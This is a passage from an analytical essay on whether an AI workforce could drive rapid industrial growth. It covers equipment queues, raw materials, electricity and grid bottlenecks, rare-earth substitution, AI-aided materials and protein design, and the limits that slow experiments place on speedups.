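Long waits for specialized equipment are a bigger threat to the early schedule. A company that orders a large gas turbine or transformer today may wait years for it, even though building one takes much less time. Binder counts only the building time, reasoning that the rest is time spent in a queue. That is reasonable once the economy has expanded its turbine factories, but buyers in the first few years would still face the queue, and it would get longer as everyone tried to expand at once. Binder's compressed schedule also assumes that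 AI eliminates all regulatory waiting.

Averages also hide shortages. A table with 71 industries counts a dollar of machinery the same way whether it buys a lathe or a machine that prints advanced chips. If only one company can make a certain machine, and expanding that company takes five years, spare capacity elsewhere in the machinery industry won't help. In terms of the weak-links model, using the table means assuming perfect substitution within each industry.

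One reader of *Part 1* argued on these grounds that production of advanced chips might be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips account for a small part of the necessary capital and that an industry with long lead times can compensate by expanding more, but he had not investigated the question in detail. His reply is stronger for the long run than for the first few years, because a shortage of an essential item can hold up production even if the item is a small share of the cost.

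Imports raise the same difficulty for a single country. *Part 1* treats the economy as closed, and Binder's build-out holds net exports fixed, so all production above today's level has to come from domestic factories. The calculation does not test whether the country can make what it now buys abroad. A machine tool from Japan enters the American recipes as a dollar amount of machinery, and the model assumes American machinery firms can supply the next one, though they might first have to learn how. AI engineers could help them learn, but becoming a skilled supplier also takes test equipment and years of production experience.

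A comparison of 18 wealthy countries suggests that the final growth rate depends little on where the factories are, since most of the countries have rates close to that of the United States. Binder found no reliable data for China but expects somewhat faster growth there, because its industries use more labor and less capital. Countries' starting positions could differ much more, since some already make most of their own machinery and others import it.

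### Ores, oil and land

Fast growth would force mining companies to use poorer deposits, which take more equipment per ton of metal. Binder works through this metal by metal in the appendices to *Part 1*. Iron, the most important, is so abundant that the extra cost would stay small even in an economy ten times as large. Copper would be harder to supply. Ore mined today contains about 0.5% copper, down from 2% in 1900. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would mean mining about as much copper as has been mined in all of history.

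If the economy were five times its current size, the poorest ore in use would contain about 0.25% copper, and mining a ton of copper would take twice as much equipment as today. At ten times the current size, the poorest ore would contain 0.15% and mining would take 3.3 times as much equipment. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms are bound inside ordinary rock, and the energy needed to extract them rises by a factor of 100 to 1,000. But because mining is a small part of the economy, poorer ores lower the growth rate only from 0.79 a year to about 0.77. Manufacturers could also replace much of the copper in wiring with aluminum.

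Some minor metals may be harder to supply than copper. Dysprosium, a rare earth used in high-temperature magnets, comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar. Miners can't extract it without also digging up large amounts of other rare earths that few people want. Magnets without rare earths are far weaker. Mining enough dysprosium for an economy five or ten times larger would be expensive but not impossible.

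Oil would run short much sooner. Binder estimates that companies can still recover about 1,500 billion barrels, and that doubling the world's physical capital by present methods would use 700 to 1,000 billion. A fivefold increase would take at least 2,500 billion, far more than companies can recover. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times as large, and coal longer still, though burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate. So the first doubling could run on fossil fuels, but an economy several times larger would need a different energy system.

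Land is missing from the calculation because no industry produces it. A few doublings would not use up the land for factories, but they could use up the sites that already have a road, water, a grid connection and neighbors who don't object. Where those sites run out, the construction delay would be longer than the half year in Binder's build-out.

These raw-material estimates cover the whole world, but a country can use only the deposits it controls and what others will sell it. A shortage of dysprosium or copper could therefore slow one country's build-out even if the world has plenty.

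### Would anyone pay for it?

In Binder's build-out, the planner knows from the first day that machines will soon do everything, and moves resources accordingly. With consumption held at today's level, investment passes 60% of output by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Gross private investment in the United States is now about 18% of GDP. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, rightly objects that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

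In Binder's model, fast growth doesn't require extreme saving. If people saved roughly as much as they do today, electricity output would double in about 3.8 years with plants running around the clock and no construction delays, compared with 2.4 years with no limit on saving. With a savings rate of 30% and a full year's delay, it would still double within seven years. Raising the savings rate above about 70% makes no difference, because the industries that produce machines can't expand any faster.

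It is harder to judge whether markets would direct even that much money to the right places. High profits would attract investors, and Binder expects them to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, and idle factories would restart.

But a company that makes transformers will build a second factory only if it believes the orders will last. If the boom ends, it will be left with an expensive idle factory, and if the boom continues, robots may soon build a rival factory for half the price. Both possibilities make investors favor projects that pay back quickly. A robot that earns back its cost in six months is a good purchase even if next year's model is much cheaper, but a power plant that takes fifteen years to do so is risky. Very high electricity prices would shorten that time, and a large customer such as an AI company could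 reduce the risk by signing a long contract, or could build the plant itself.

Consumers might resist too. For the first few years they would compete with robot makers for steel, electricity and builders, and would face higher prices before goods became abundant. A reader of *Part 1* asked who would buy the output of an economy that doubled so often. Another replied that companies or states in an arms race have no natural limit to what they want to build. In that case there would be enough buyers, but the fastest growth would depend on a government or a few firms being willing to put factories ahead of consumption for years.

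## Building the energy supply

A country needs electricity both to run AI workers and to power the factories they might direct. In Binder's build-out, electricity supply is the slowest part to grow, taking about four years to double. Data centers need far less electricity than a doubling would add, so a country could power its AI workers long before it could power an industrial boom.

### How much power an AI worker uses

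Epoch AI's *AI energy use* attributes about 40% of the power used in AI data centers to GPUs, the chips that do the calculations. Most of the rest goes to other server parts, networking and cooling. An H100 GPU draws up to 700 watts, so a data center needs about 1,750 watts for each one. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each of OpenAI's chips could run about 15 AI workers, which comes to roughly 120 watts per worker, a little more than a human body uses at rest. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one worker costs about $100 a year. The number of workers per chip is very uncertain, but even at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the electricity would cost about $1,800 per worker a year.

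On the central estimate, one gigawatt can run about eight million AI workers. The world's AI data centers had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to peak demand in New York State. However, companies use much of that capacity for training and other work.

All data centers, including those that store files and stream video, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity. TechCentral.ie's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) reports a slightly higher figure, about 1,000 terawatt-hours, from the agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026. The higher figure comes from a scenario based on governments' stated policies, according to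 Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

Data centers would need about 100 terawatt-hours more each year, a modest amount compared with the growth in output from renewables alone, which is about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. AI companies struggle to get enough power at a particular place by a particular date. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts. That is roughly Britain's peak demand. In some of the main markets, the planned data centers would together need more power than the whole market's current peak demand, according to 界面新闻's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026).

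### From an empty site to a working power plant

A developer who wants to build a power plant first needs a site with a power line nearby, and fuel, sun or wind. The grid operator then studies what would happen if the plant connected. Engineers simulate the network at busy and quiet hours, and with important lines out of service, to see whether anything would overload. If so, the developer may have to pay for a new transformer or a stronger line. When one developer drops out because of the cost, the results change for other developers waiting to connect, and the engineers may have to start again.

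The developer also applies for permits, orders equipment and hires construction crews. Finally, the grid company connects the plant and tests it. A data center goes through most of the same steps to get power from the grid. AI workers could help at every stage, but they couldn't finish any of them alone:

| Stage | Work at a computer | What else takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Comparing land, weather and grid maps | Owners agreeing to sell or lease |
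| Grid study | Building models, running and rerunning simulations | Developers deciding whether to pay for upgrades |
| Permit | Drafting applications and environmental reports | Field surveys, officials, courts and neighbors |
| Equipment order | Writing specifications, comparing suppliers | Factories with full order books |
| Construction | Scheduling crews and deliveries | Concrete, cranes, electricians and weather |
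| Connection | Planning tests, analyzing results | Substation work, and waiting for a safe time to switch off a line |

How long all this takes depends on the technology. These are rough figures for the United States:

| Project | Time before construction | Construction | Usual cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farm with batteries | 2 to 5 years | 1 to 2 years | Grid connection |
| Large gas plant | 3 to 5 years or more | 2 to 3 years | Turbines |
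| Large nuclear reactor | 4 years or more | About 10 years | Construction |
| Long transmission line | 5 to 15 years | 2 to 4 years | Approval of the route |

The construction time for nuclear power is based on the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which took about ten years each. China usually builds a reactor in five to seven years. Restarting a closed reactor is quicker. The owner of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania aims to restart an 835-megawatt reactor in 2027 to supply Microsoft, and a small new reactor in Tennessee should deliver up to 50 megawatts from 2030, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*. Together, the two reactors would supply less than one gigawatt.

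Transmission lines can take the longest because they cross land that belongs to many owners and falls under many authorities. The SunZia line from New Mexico to Arizona took about 17 years to go from proposal to the start of construction, and then only about three years to build.

### Queues for equipment and connections

*Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) lists what is holding up data centers: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, computer memory and advanced chip packaging. Memory and packaging limit the supply of AI chips, and the IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

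Gas turbines are the hardest piece of power equipment to get. Orders rose by 70% in 2025, and a buyer of a large model may now wait five years or more. A large transformer takes two to four years. Turbine makers have reason to be careful about expanding, since American demand collapsed in the early 2000s after a boom in gas plants. Expanding also requires specialized suppliers. The hottest turbine blades, for instance, are single crystals of metal that few foundries can cast.

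The queues for grid connections are longer still. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting, including power plants, batteries, and large users such as data centers, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market.

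Grid connection queues contain more projects than developers will build. Developers often apply in several places and keep the best site, and historically they have completed fewer than a fifth of the projects in American queues. But speculative applications delay serious ones, because engineers have to study them all. In the United States, the typical time between applying for a connection and starting operation rose from less than two years for plants that started in 2008 to about five years for those that started in 2023.

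### What faster desk work would save

Grid studies are the best candidate for automation, since they consist almost entirely of calculation. In a 2025 trial, MISO, which runs the grid in much of the American Midwest, used automation software to reproduce a study of connection requests in about ten days. The original study had taken nearly two years. The software was a specialized simulation program, so the result is little evidence about AI workers in particular, but it suggests that most of those two years went into work that computers can do.

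Whether such a saving brings a plant into operation sooner depends on what else the developer is waiting for. Suppose a solar farm needs two years of grid study, then one year for permits, then 18 months of construction. Cutting the study to a month would reduce the total from four and a half years to about two and a half, provided the developer could get a transformer in time. But suppose a gas plant needs the same grid study, and its turbine takes five years to arrive when the developer orders it on the first day. Cutting the study to a month would then save no time, because the developer would still be waiting for the turbine.

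AI could also get more out of existing lines. Grid companies usually limit how much power a line carries by assuming hot, still weather, when the wire cools slowly. With sensors and good forecasts, they can send more on a cold or windy day. Other devices push power from crowded lines onto emptier ones. The IEA estimates that such technology, combined with more flexible rules for connecting, could make room for up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts in the queues. Much of that gain depends on regulators, but a large part of the queue might not have to wait for new lines.

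Operators already use AI to monitor transformers and other equipment for signs of failure. Google reported in 2016 that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling its data centers by up to 40%. There are few good measurements of how much time AI saves in designing power plants. It may save little on solar farms, which consist mostly of standard parts. It could save more on new types of reactor, which require years of design and safety analysis, but the developer would still have to build and test a reactor.

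Power companies have been slow to use available AI tools. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier to adopting AI. Plentiful AI workers could supply those skills. They would have more trouble with scattered or secret data, because open data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

### Getting around the grid

AI companies are turning to on-site power instead of waiting for the grid to expand. In the United States, developers plan 47 gigawatts of gas plants at data center sites, according to Kauf. Satellite images show that land clearing or construction has begun on about a fifth of the projects. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants to be powering data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States.

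A data center that makes all its own electricity needs spare generators for when one breaks down or needs maintenance. Its demand can also swing by more than half its capacity within a second. Developers therefore have to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center uses. On-site plants also compete for scarce turbines, so the IEA doubts that building one will always be faster than getting a grid connection. Smaller turbines and engines may be available sooner, but they usually burn more fuel.

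An oversized on-site gas plant costs little compared with the computing it powers. Investors will put about $4 trillion into data centers by 2030, according to a Jiemian News report on the *World Energy Outlook*. Data centers' average power use would rise by about 59 gigawatts over that period, so the investment is about $68 billion per additional gigawatt. If a gas plant costs $2.5 billion per gigawatt, an oversized on-site plant would cost $3.3 to $4.3 billion, or 5% to 6% of the $68 billion. Part of the $4 trillion will replace old chips, so the true cost of adding a gigawatt is lower. Even if it were half as much, the plant would add only 10% to 13%.

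High electricity prices also matter little. Paying 20 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 10 would cost a one-gigawatt data center about $0.9 billion more a year, or roughly $110 for each of its eight million AI workers. Even if each worker earned only $1,000 a year, a one-year delay would cost the company $8 billion. This helps explain CSIS's observation that developers care far more about how soon they can get power than about its price.

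Batteries and flexible demand can also help data centers connect to the grid sooner. A grid that can't supply a new data center on the hottest afternoons may have plenty of spare capacity for the rest of the year. If the data center agrees to use less power when the grid is short of power, the operator may be able to connect it before building new lines. A data center that switched off completely for 50 hours a year would lose 0.6% of its computing time, and with batteries or generators it could keep running. The IEA expects data centers to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, which they also need to smooth sudden swings in demand.

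Companies can also build elsewhere, since AI workers can serve customers thousands of kilometers away and often don't need to be near a city. Yet 19 of the 21 large AI data centers that Kauf counted under construction in the United States were within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people. Builders want workers, roads and fiber-optic cables, but many could probably build farther out if power were plentiful there. eWeek reports that advisers to the US energy secretary have warned that some companies are considering other countries. Moving abroad solves the company's power problem but leaves part of the American AI workforce dependent on another government.

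### How fast the United States and China build

China adds generating capacity many times faster than the United States. In 2024 it added about 430 gigawatts, compared with about 50 in the United States. In both countries, much of the new capacity was solar, which produces much less electricity per gigawatt over a year than a gas or nuclear plant can.

Growth in consumption is a fairer comparison. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts that demand will grow this year by 5.5% in China and by close to 2% in the United States. China used more than 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2025, about two and a half times as much as the United States, so these rates mean an increase of around 570 terawatt-hours in China and around 85 in the United States. China's increase is larger than the amount all the world's data centers used in 2025. PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in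 ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA* reports that China will account for almost half of global demand growth over four years, adding about as much as the European Union consumes today.

The US power supply has grown slowly partly because demand hardly rose for a long period, so utilities had little reason to build. That slow growth therefore understates what the country could do now that customers are willing to pay. China's advantage is that it already has the factories and trained crews. *The Weakest Link*, an analysis by the American advocacy group ARI, also points to central planning, which lets China build infrastructure before anyone can be sure it will make money. Building this early risks leaving some expensive plants idle.

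Chips are scarcer in China than in the United States, which limits how many AI workers China's extra electricity can run. ARI estimates that data centers used 140 terawatt-hours in China in 2024 and 184 to 231 in the United States. Those amounts are less than 2% of China's electricity and around 5% of America's. China could power several times as many chips as it has, even inefficient ones, while the United States has trouble finding power for the chips it can buy.

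The difference matters more for industry. At this year's growth rates, electricity consumption would double in about 13 years in China and 35 in the United States. Binder's four-year schedule would require much faster growth in either country, but China would start much closer to the required rate.

### How long power will stay scarce

Epoch AI has become less worried about power. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, its earlier study of how large training runs could become, identified power as the constraint most likely to bind first, ahead of chip manufacturing. By December 2025, Epoch AI's researchers were arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. CSIS, by contrast, calls electricity "the binding constraint" on American computing.

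Recent construction supports Epoch AI's later view. The IEA found from satellite images that the largest AI data centers more than tripled their total capacity in 18 months. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, the record would grow fivefold in about two years. The think tank IFP argues that the United States will probably have to build five-gigawatt clusters within five years to stay at the forefront of AI.

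The IEA forecasts much slower growth. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose by 50% in 2025, but the IEA expects it only to triple by 2030, which is about 25% a year. Li found that the world's computing power for AI had recently grown 2.6-fold in a year. Sustaining that pace with only 25% more electricity a year would require chips to become twice as efficient every year, but their efficiency has improved by closer to 40% a year. So either growth in computing slows sharply or the IEA's figure is too low. The agency says growth could speed up after 2030, once manufacturers have expanded.

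Even a tight supply of power would not hold the number of AI workers constant. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen by at least a factor of ten a year, according to the IEA. More demanding uses have absorbed much of the gain, since a task for an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. But if electricity became the scarcest input, companies would have a strong reason to use those gains to run more workers.

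Power shortages seem more likely to delay data centers by a few years than to limit them permanently. Data centers will use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, and their owners can outbid almost anyone for power. The main threat to this view is local opposition, because money may not persuade people who object to a gas plant next door or blame data centers for their electricity bills. Developers can look elsewhere, but good sites will become harder to find as projects get larger.

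When an AI company outbids a utility for a turbine, it gets power sooner, but the country has no more turbines than before. Outbidding other buyers therefore can't double a country's electricity supply. Doubling American supply in four years would mean adding more than 1,000 terawatt-hours of annual generation each year, about as much as the whole world now adds from renewables.

The IEA estimates that economic growth from AI would raise global energy demand by only 1% to 4% in 2035. But it assumes that most of the growth occurs in knowledge-intensive services, which use little energy. If AI workers direct large numbers of new steel mills and robot factories, that estimate will be far too low.

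Solar power with batteries is probably the quickest way to expand on this scale, because factories can mass-produce the parts and crews can install them within a year or two. Companies could also build new factories beside new solar farms to avoid waiting for long transmission lines. However, China makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels and most of its batteries. It also processed 99% of the world's heavy rare earths in 2023, according to ARI, and some wind turbines and electric motors need these metals. The United States could build its own supply chain, but it would first have to use some of its scarce machinery, power and construction workers to do so.

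## Designing around scarce inputs, and the experiments this takes

A country that can't buy enough of a material can also learn to use less of it, or none. This takes time, because companies build equipment around particular inputs. A glass furnace that burns natural gas will need about as much gas per ton of glass next year as it does now, whatever gas costs. But engineers can design a furnace that uses less gas or runs on electricity, and the company can install it when the old one wears out. When an input becomes scarce and expensive, companies aim more of their research at saving it, which economists call directed technical change. Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't include this response, which was one of Coey's main criticisms.

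### Energy after the price shocks

Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2012), in *Energy-Saving Technical Change*, used American data from 1949 to 2009 to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between fossil energy and a bundle of labor and capital that together produce output. For any assumed σ, the figures for output, energy use and prices imply how efficiently the economy used energy each year. With σ at 0.8, efficiency would have had to rise more than 500-fold between 1980 and 1998 and then collapse, which is absurd. Efficiency changes smoothly, as one would expect of technology, only if σ is below about 0.05. The best estimate was 0.0044, which is indistinguishable from zero.

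Over longer periods, efficiency followed prices. It grew by 0.15% a year until 1973, while energy was getting cheaper. After that year's oil shock, it grew by 3.69% a year until 1981, enough to get a third more output from each unit of energy. Efficiency growth slowed to 1.8% a year when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s, then picked up to 2.35% when they rose again. The timing fits the theory, but evidence from one country and a few price swings can't rule out other causes, such as government efficiency rules.

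Lan, Patnam and colleagues (2026) find similar results in European data. Their IMF working paper, *A Silver Lining?*, estimates σ at 0.04 to 0.06 in the short run and 0.3 in the medium term. The medium-term estimate comes mostly from comparing countries, so "medium term" has no exact length here.

Suppose energy makes up 5% of costs and a country suddenly loses half its supply. In the weak-links formula, output falls by 41% if σ is 0.05, by 8% if it is 0.3, and by 3% if it is 1. No country in the data has lost half its energy, so these figures only illustrate the formula, but they show how much of the damage depends on the time people have to adjust.

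The adjustment has been slow, however. In 2022, European gas prices briefly exceeded ten times their level of early 2021. Lan and colleagues estimate that the price rise will have made the euro area about 3% more energy-efficient by 2027 than it would otherwise have been. They put the loss of potential output at 0.8%, compared with 1.3% if efficiency had responded much less. But an industry trying to double in four years needs a far larger efficiency gain than 3%. Much of the price increase had gone by 2023, and a lasting shortage would presumably have drawn a stronger response. But about a third of Germany's fall in gas use per unit of output came from a shift toward industries that use less energy, and a country in the middle of an industrial build-out couldn't save energy that way.

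More researchers might have sped this up. In the American data, energy efficiency grew fastest when the efficiency of labor and capital grew slowly. Each percentage point of lower growth in labor and capital efficiency went with 1.23 points of higher growth in energy efficiency. Hassler and colleagues interpret this as a sign that companies have a limited supply of research effort to divide between the two. A large AI workforce could pursue both, which is one of the better reasons to expect faster substitution than in the past.

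AI workers wouldn't make old equipment wear out any sooner. If companies replace a tenth of their machines each year, 59% of today's machines will still be running after five years. Fast growth makes old machines a smaller share of the total. If the stock of machines doubles every year, at least half of them are less than a year old. But designs that don't need the scarce input have to be ready when the new factories are built, or companies will fill those factories with equipment that does need it.

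The very long run is harder to estimate. The 2012 draft implied that energy would eventually take about half of all income if oil were its only source. In the published version, *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), Hassler and colleagues find that growth can continue even if energy prices rise forever, with energy taking only a modest share of income.

### China's rare-earth restrictions of 2010

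Rare earths are a better test for a contest between countries, because China controls most of the supply and has cut it on purpose. After a territorial dispute with Japan in 2010, China tightened its export limits. World prices rose by factors of 10 to 45 and stayed high for about five years, until China relaxed the limits following a World Trade Organization ruling.

Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, collected patents that mention rare earths and used a language model to pick out those that improve how an industry uses these materials. Outside China, patents for using rare earths more efficiently or replacing them surged, growing faster than patenting in general. Within the first year, Toyota, Honda and other carmakers announced efforts to use less of them. Industries that depended heavily on rare earths also increased their exports.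 For an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average, yearly export growth rose by an extra 0.35 percentage points.

Alfaro and colleagues then built a model of world trade. When they held technology fixed, the restrictions made China considerably richer and other countries poorer, but the other countries avoided almost all of that loss when companies could direct their research.

Dependence on China continued after the episode, partly because prices fell again, which made alternative supplies much less profitable. China still processes about 90% of the world's rare earths. In October 2025 it introduced controls that covered exports to every country and even some products made outside China (IFP, 2025). After fifteen years of research, manufacturers had learned to use less of these materials, but most still needed some.

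### From a formula to a factory

Most rare-earth demand by value comes from permanent magnets, which go into electric motors, wind turbines, loudspeakers and missiles. A company that wants to replace such a magnet starts with a candidate, which is a chemical formula with predicted properties. The next stage is a working sample, a few grams that someone has made and measured. A product made at scale is much further off, because it requires a process that gives the same result every time at a tolerable price, customers who have tested the magnet in their own motors, and a factory.

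AI has shortened the search for candidates more than the other steps. *This New Scientific Breakthrough Could Lead To Magnets Without Any Rare Earth* (Bradley, June 2026) describes a system for proposing rare-earth-free magnets at Ames National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. The system builds on DuctGPT, a model that Ames first developed to find metals for fusion power plants. It uses the physics of electrons as well as past data, so it can look beyond variations on known materials. It also considers the price and availability of the ingredients, since a magnet that needs another scarce metal would solve little. So far the system has produced only candidates.

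Other groups have gone on to make samples. In 2024 the British company Materials Nexus announced a rare-earth-free magnet that had taken three months from AI search to laboratory test. Microsoft researchers reported in January 2025 that they had used their model MatterGen to design materials with a target stiffness of 200 gigapascals. They made one of the candidates, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and measured a stiffness of 169 gigapascals, which is close for a first attempt. A chemist later argued that the compound was not new, because others had described it in 1972 and it was in the model's training data.

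For the later stages, the most advanced case is iron nitride, a compound of iron and nitrogen, though it did not come from AI. Chemists described it in 1951, and a Japanese group reported in 1972 that it was exceptionally magnetic, but decades passed before anyone could make a useful magnet from it. The American company Niron Magnetics attributes the delay to the extremely fine powders its process starts with, because instruments that can measure them properly have existed for only about 15 years (Judd, 2026, *Niron Magnetics Raises First Steel at Sartell Plant*).

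Niron's technology came from research that began at the University of Minnesota in 2013. The company built a pilot plant in Minneapolis, broke ground on its first commercial factory in 2025 and raised the first steel in September 2026. It expects the factory to be fully operational around the end of 2027, with a capacity of 1,500 tons a year. According to Investing News Network's *Niron Magnetics to Build US$1.8 Billion Alabama Plant* (2026), construction of a second factory, with a capacity of 10,000 tons, should begin in 2028 and production in 2029.

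If Niron keeps to this schedule, it will have taken about 12 years to get from research to the first groundbreaking, and four more to reach production in a high-volume plant. The two factories together would supply at most about 5% of the world's magnets. They would matter more to the United States, because it imports less than 10,000 tons of magnets a year directly from China, though many more arrive inside finished products.

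AI might have saved some of those 12 years by planning experiments and interpreting measurements, but it could not have saved much by finding the formula. A finished magnet also has to suit its use. Iron nitride demagnetizes more easily than the best rare-earth magnets in a strong opposing field, and it starts to break down at around 200°C, so it is a poor replacement for the dysprosium magnets in the hottest motors. Each customer therefore has to test it in each design under heat, vibration and moisture, which often takes carmakers years.

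Sometimes a company can redesign a product so that it doesn't need a new material. Some electric cars already use motors with copper coils in place of permanent magnets. These motors tend to be bulkier or less efficient, but engineers know how to build them, and redesigning a product around a known part is mostly desk work. For a country that needs results quickly, AI workers may be more useful for thousands of such redesigns than for discovering materials.

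The history of iron nitride also fits an argument in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, by the American think tank EIG. EIG draws on a study of more than four decades of American firms, in which Teresa Fort and colleagues found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to, and that ideas still help firms grow. Yet growth has been weak, because something else has been slowing all firms down. EIG infers that millions of AI researchers might not produce a boom. This warning is fair for ideas in general, but it applies less to a severe shortage, where the firm that solves the problem has customers waiting.

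### Eleven percent of 322 proteins

Biology has better data on how often AI designs work, because laboratories can make and test hundreds of proteins at once. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many drugs work by attaching to one of the body's proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, 2026, reports laboratory tests of proteins that a general-purpose model designed.

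In the first experiment, researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where a new protein should attach. The model wrote code to design small proteins that would fit. A specialized model then supplied the amino acid sequences, and other specialized models helped choose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. The rate depended heavily on the target, with 18 successes for the easiest and one for the hardest (羅, 2026, *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*).

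凤凰網's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares the result with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, though not all the targets were the same. On a computer benchmark, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but nobody has tested those designs in a laboratory. OpenAI wrote about an earlier protein model that evaluations run only on a computer are often of limited value.

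Improving an existing protein is easier than starting from nothing. When GPT-6.2 rewrote the binding loops of six small antibodies, 70% of the 182 new versions still attached to their targets. So did 66% of 272 fragments based on antibodies that doctors already use. In 2025, OpenAI and Retro Biosciences redesigned two proteins that turn ordinary cells into stem cells. The Decoder reported that the new versions worked up to 50 times better in tests.

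Even if each design has only an 11% chance of success, a laboratory that tests 20 at once has a 90% chance of at least one success in a single round. For the same chance on the hardest target, it would need to test almost 150 designs (assuming that OpenAI split its 322 evenly among the five targets), which is still feasible.

Attachment is only the first requirement, though. 羅 notes that OpenAI has yet to show that the proteins don't attach to other molecules, remain stable, have the intended biological effect, or are safe. They are working samples only in a narrow sense, and getting from there to a medicine usually takes many years. Industrial uses could come sooner because no patient has to take the protein. In 2023, chemists used a bacterial protein to separate neodymium from dysprosium, which normally takes many rounds of solvent treatment.

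### Why a ten-year project stops at four

All of these projects mix steps that AI workers can speed up with steps that take a fixed time. If AI makes a fraction p of a project's time s times as fast, then

total speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The slow steps still take 1 − p of the original time, and the others shrink to p/s. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. For a ten-year project with p at 0.6, it gives:

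| Speed of the desk work | Length of the project |
|---|---|
| As today | 10 years |
| 2 times faster | 7 years |
| 10 times faster | 4.6 years |
| 100 times faster | 4.1 years |
| Instant | 4 years |

The first tenfold increase in speed saves 5.4 years, and any further increase saves seven months at most. Once two rival countries do their desk work ten times faster than people, the one with more AI workers gains little time on any single project, but it can run more projects at once if it has enough laboratories.

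The Gradient's skeptical 2023 essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* uses the same reasoning to argue that AI will do little for science while people still do the laboratory work. The arithmetic is right, but the formula takes the slow steps as fixed, and better thinking can also reduce their number.

One way to save time on experiments is to need fewer rounds of them. If a model predicts well, the laboratory starts closer to the answer and learns more from each failure. Another way is to do more at the same time. A laboratory with enough furnaces can try 200 recipes at once instead of 20, and a company can start one stage before the previous one has finished. Moderna chose the sequence of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genome became public, and the vaccine was in general use eleven months later, partly because the company produced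 doses while its trials were still running. Simulation can also replace some physical tests, as it did long ago for many car crash tests.

Here is how this might work for a new magnet. The durations are invented. Over ten years, people spend six years on desk work. The other four years go into eight rounds of making and measuring samples, at three months each, then a year of building and tuning a pilot line, then a year-long aging test. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it:

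| Change | Total, in months | Total if desk work were instant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 48 |
| Desk work ten times faster | 55 | 48 |
| Better candidates: four rounds instead of eight | 43 | 36 |
| More samples at once: two rounds instead of four | 37 | 30 |
| Simulation saves four months of tuning | 33 | 26 |
| Aging test runs while the company builds the pilot line | 25 | 18 |

The floor falls from four years to a year and a half, and the whole project from ten years to about two. The later changes require more money and equipment. Larger rounds need more furnaces, and a company that builds its pilot line early will have wasted it if the magnet fails the aging test. The changes also depend on the quality of the predictions, which varies a lot between fields. If the model often proposes compounds nobody can make, the number of rounds might not fall at all.

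### Tests that have to take years

The aging test takes up 12 of the last 18 months in this example, and none of the changes shortened it. Engineers can shorten some aging tests with heat. As a rule of thumb, many chemical reactions double in speed with every 10°C rise, so a test at 40°C above the normal temperature imitates 20 years of aging in 15 months. This works only if the heat doesn't cause a different kind of damage. If a motor already runs at 150°C and its magnet starts to break down at 200°C, engineers have little room to raise the temperature.

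Testing for long-term toxicity is harder to speed up. In the standard study of whether a substance causes cancer, researchers dose rats for about two years, most of their natural lives. Using more rats makes the result more precise but doesn't produce it sooner. Similarly, a larger human trial finds a rare side effect sooner if it appears within days, but doesn't shorten the wait for one that takes five years to develop.

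Researchers try to avoid the wait by measuring something that changes earlier. The amount of virus in the blood shows within weeks whether an HIV drug works. Early signs can mislead, though. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol as intended, but the company stopped the main trial in 2006 because patients taking it had died at a higher rate than those who weren't. To trust a new early sign or a simulation, scientists have to compare it with real outcomes at least once. Sometimes old trial records and stored blood samples already provide the evidence, and AI workers could search these quickly. For a new type of drug, there may be no past outcomes to compare with, and drug approval adds further delay.

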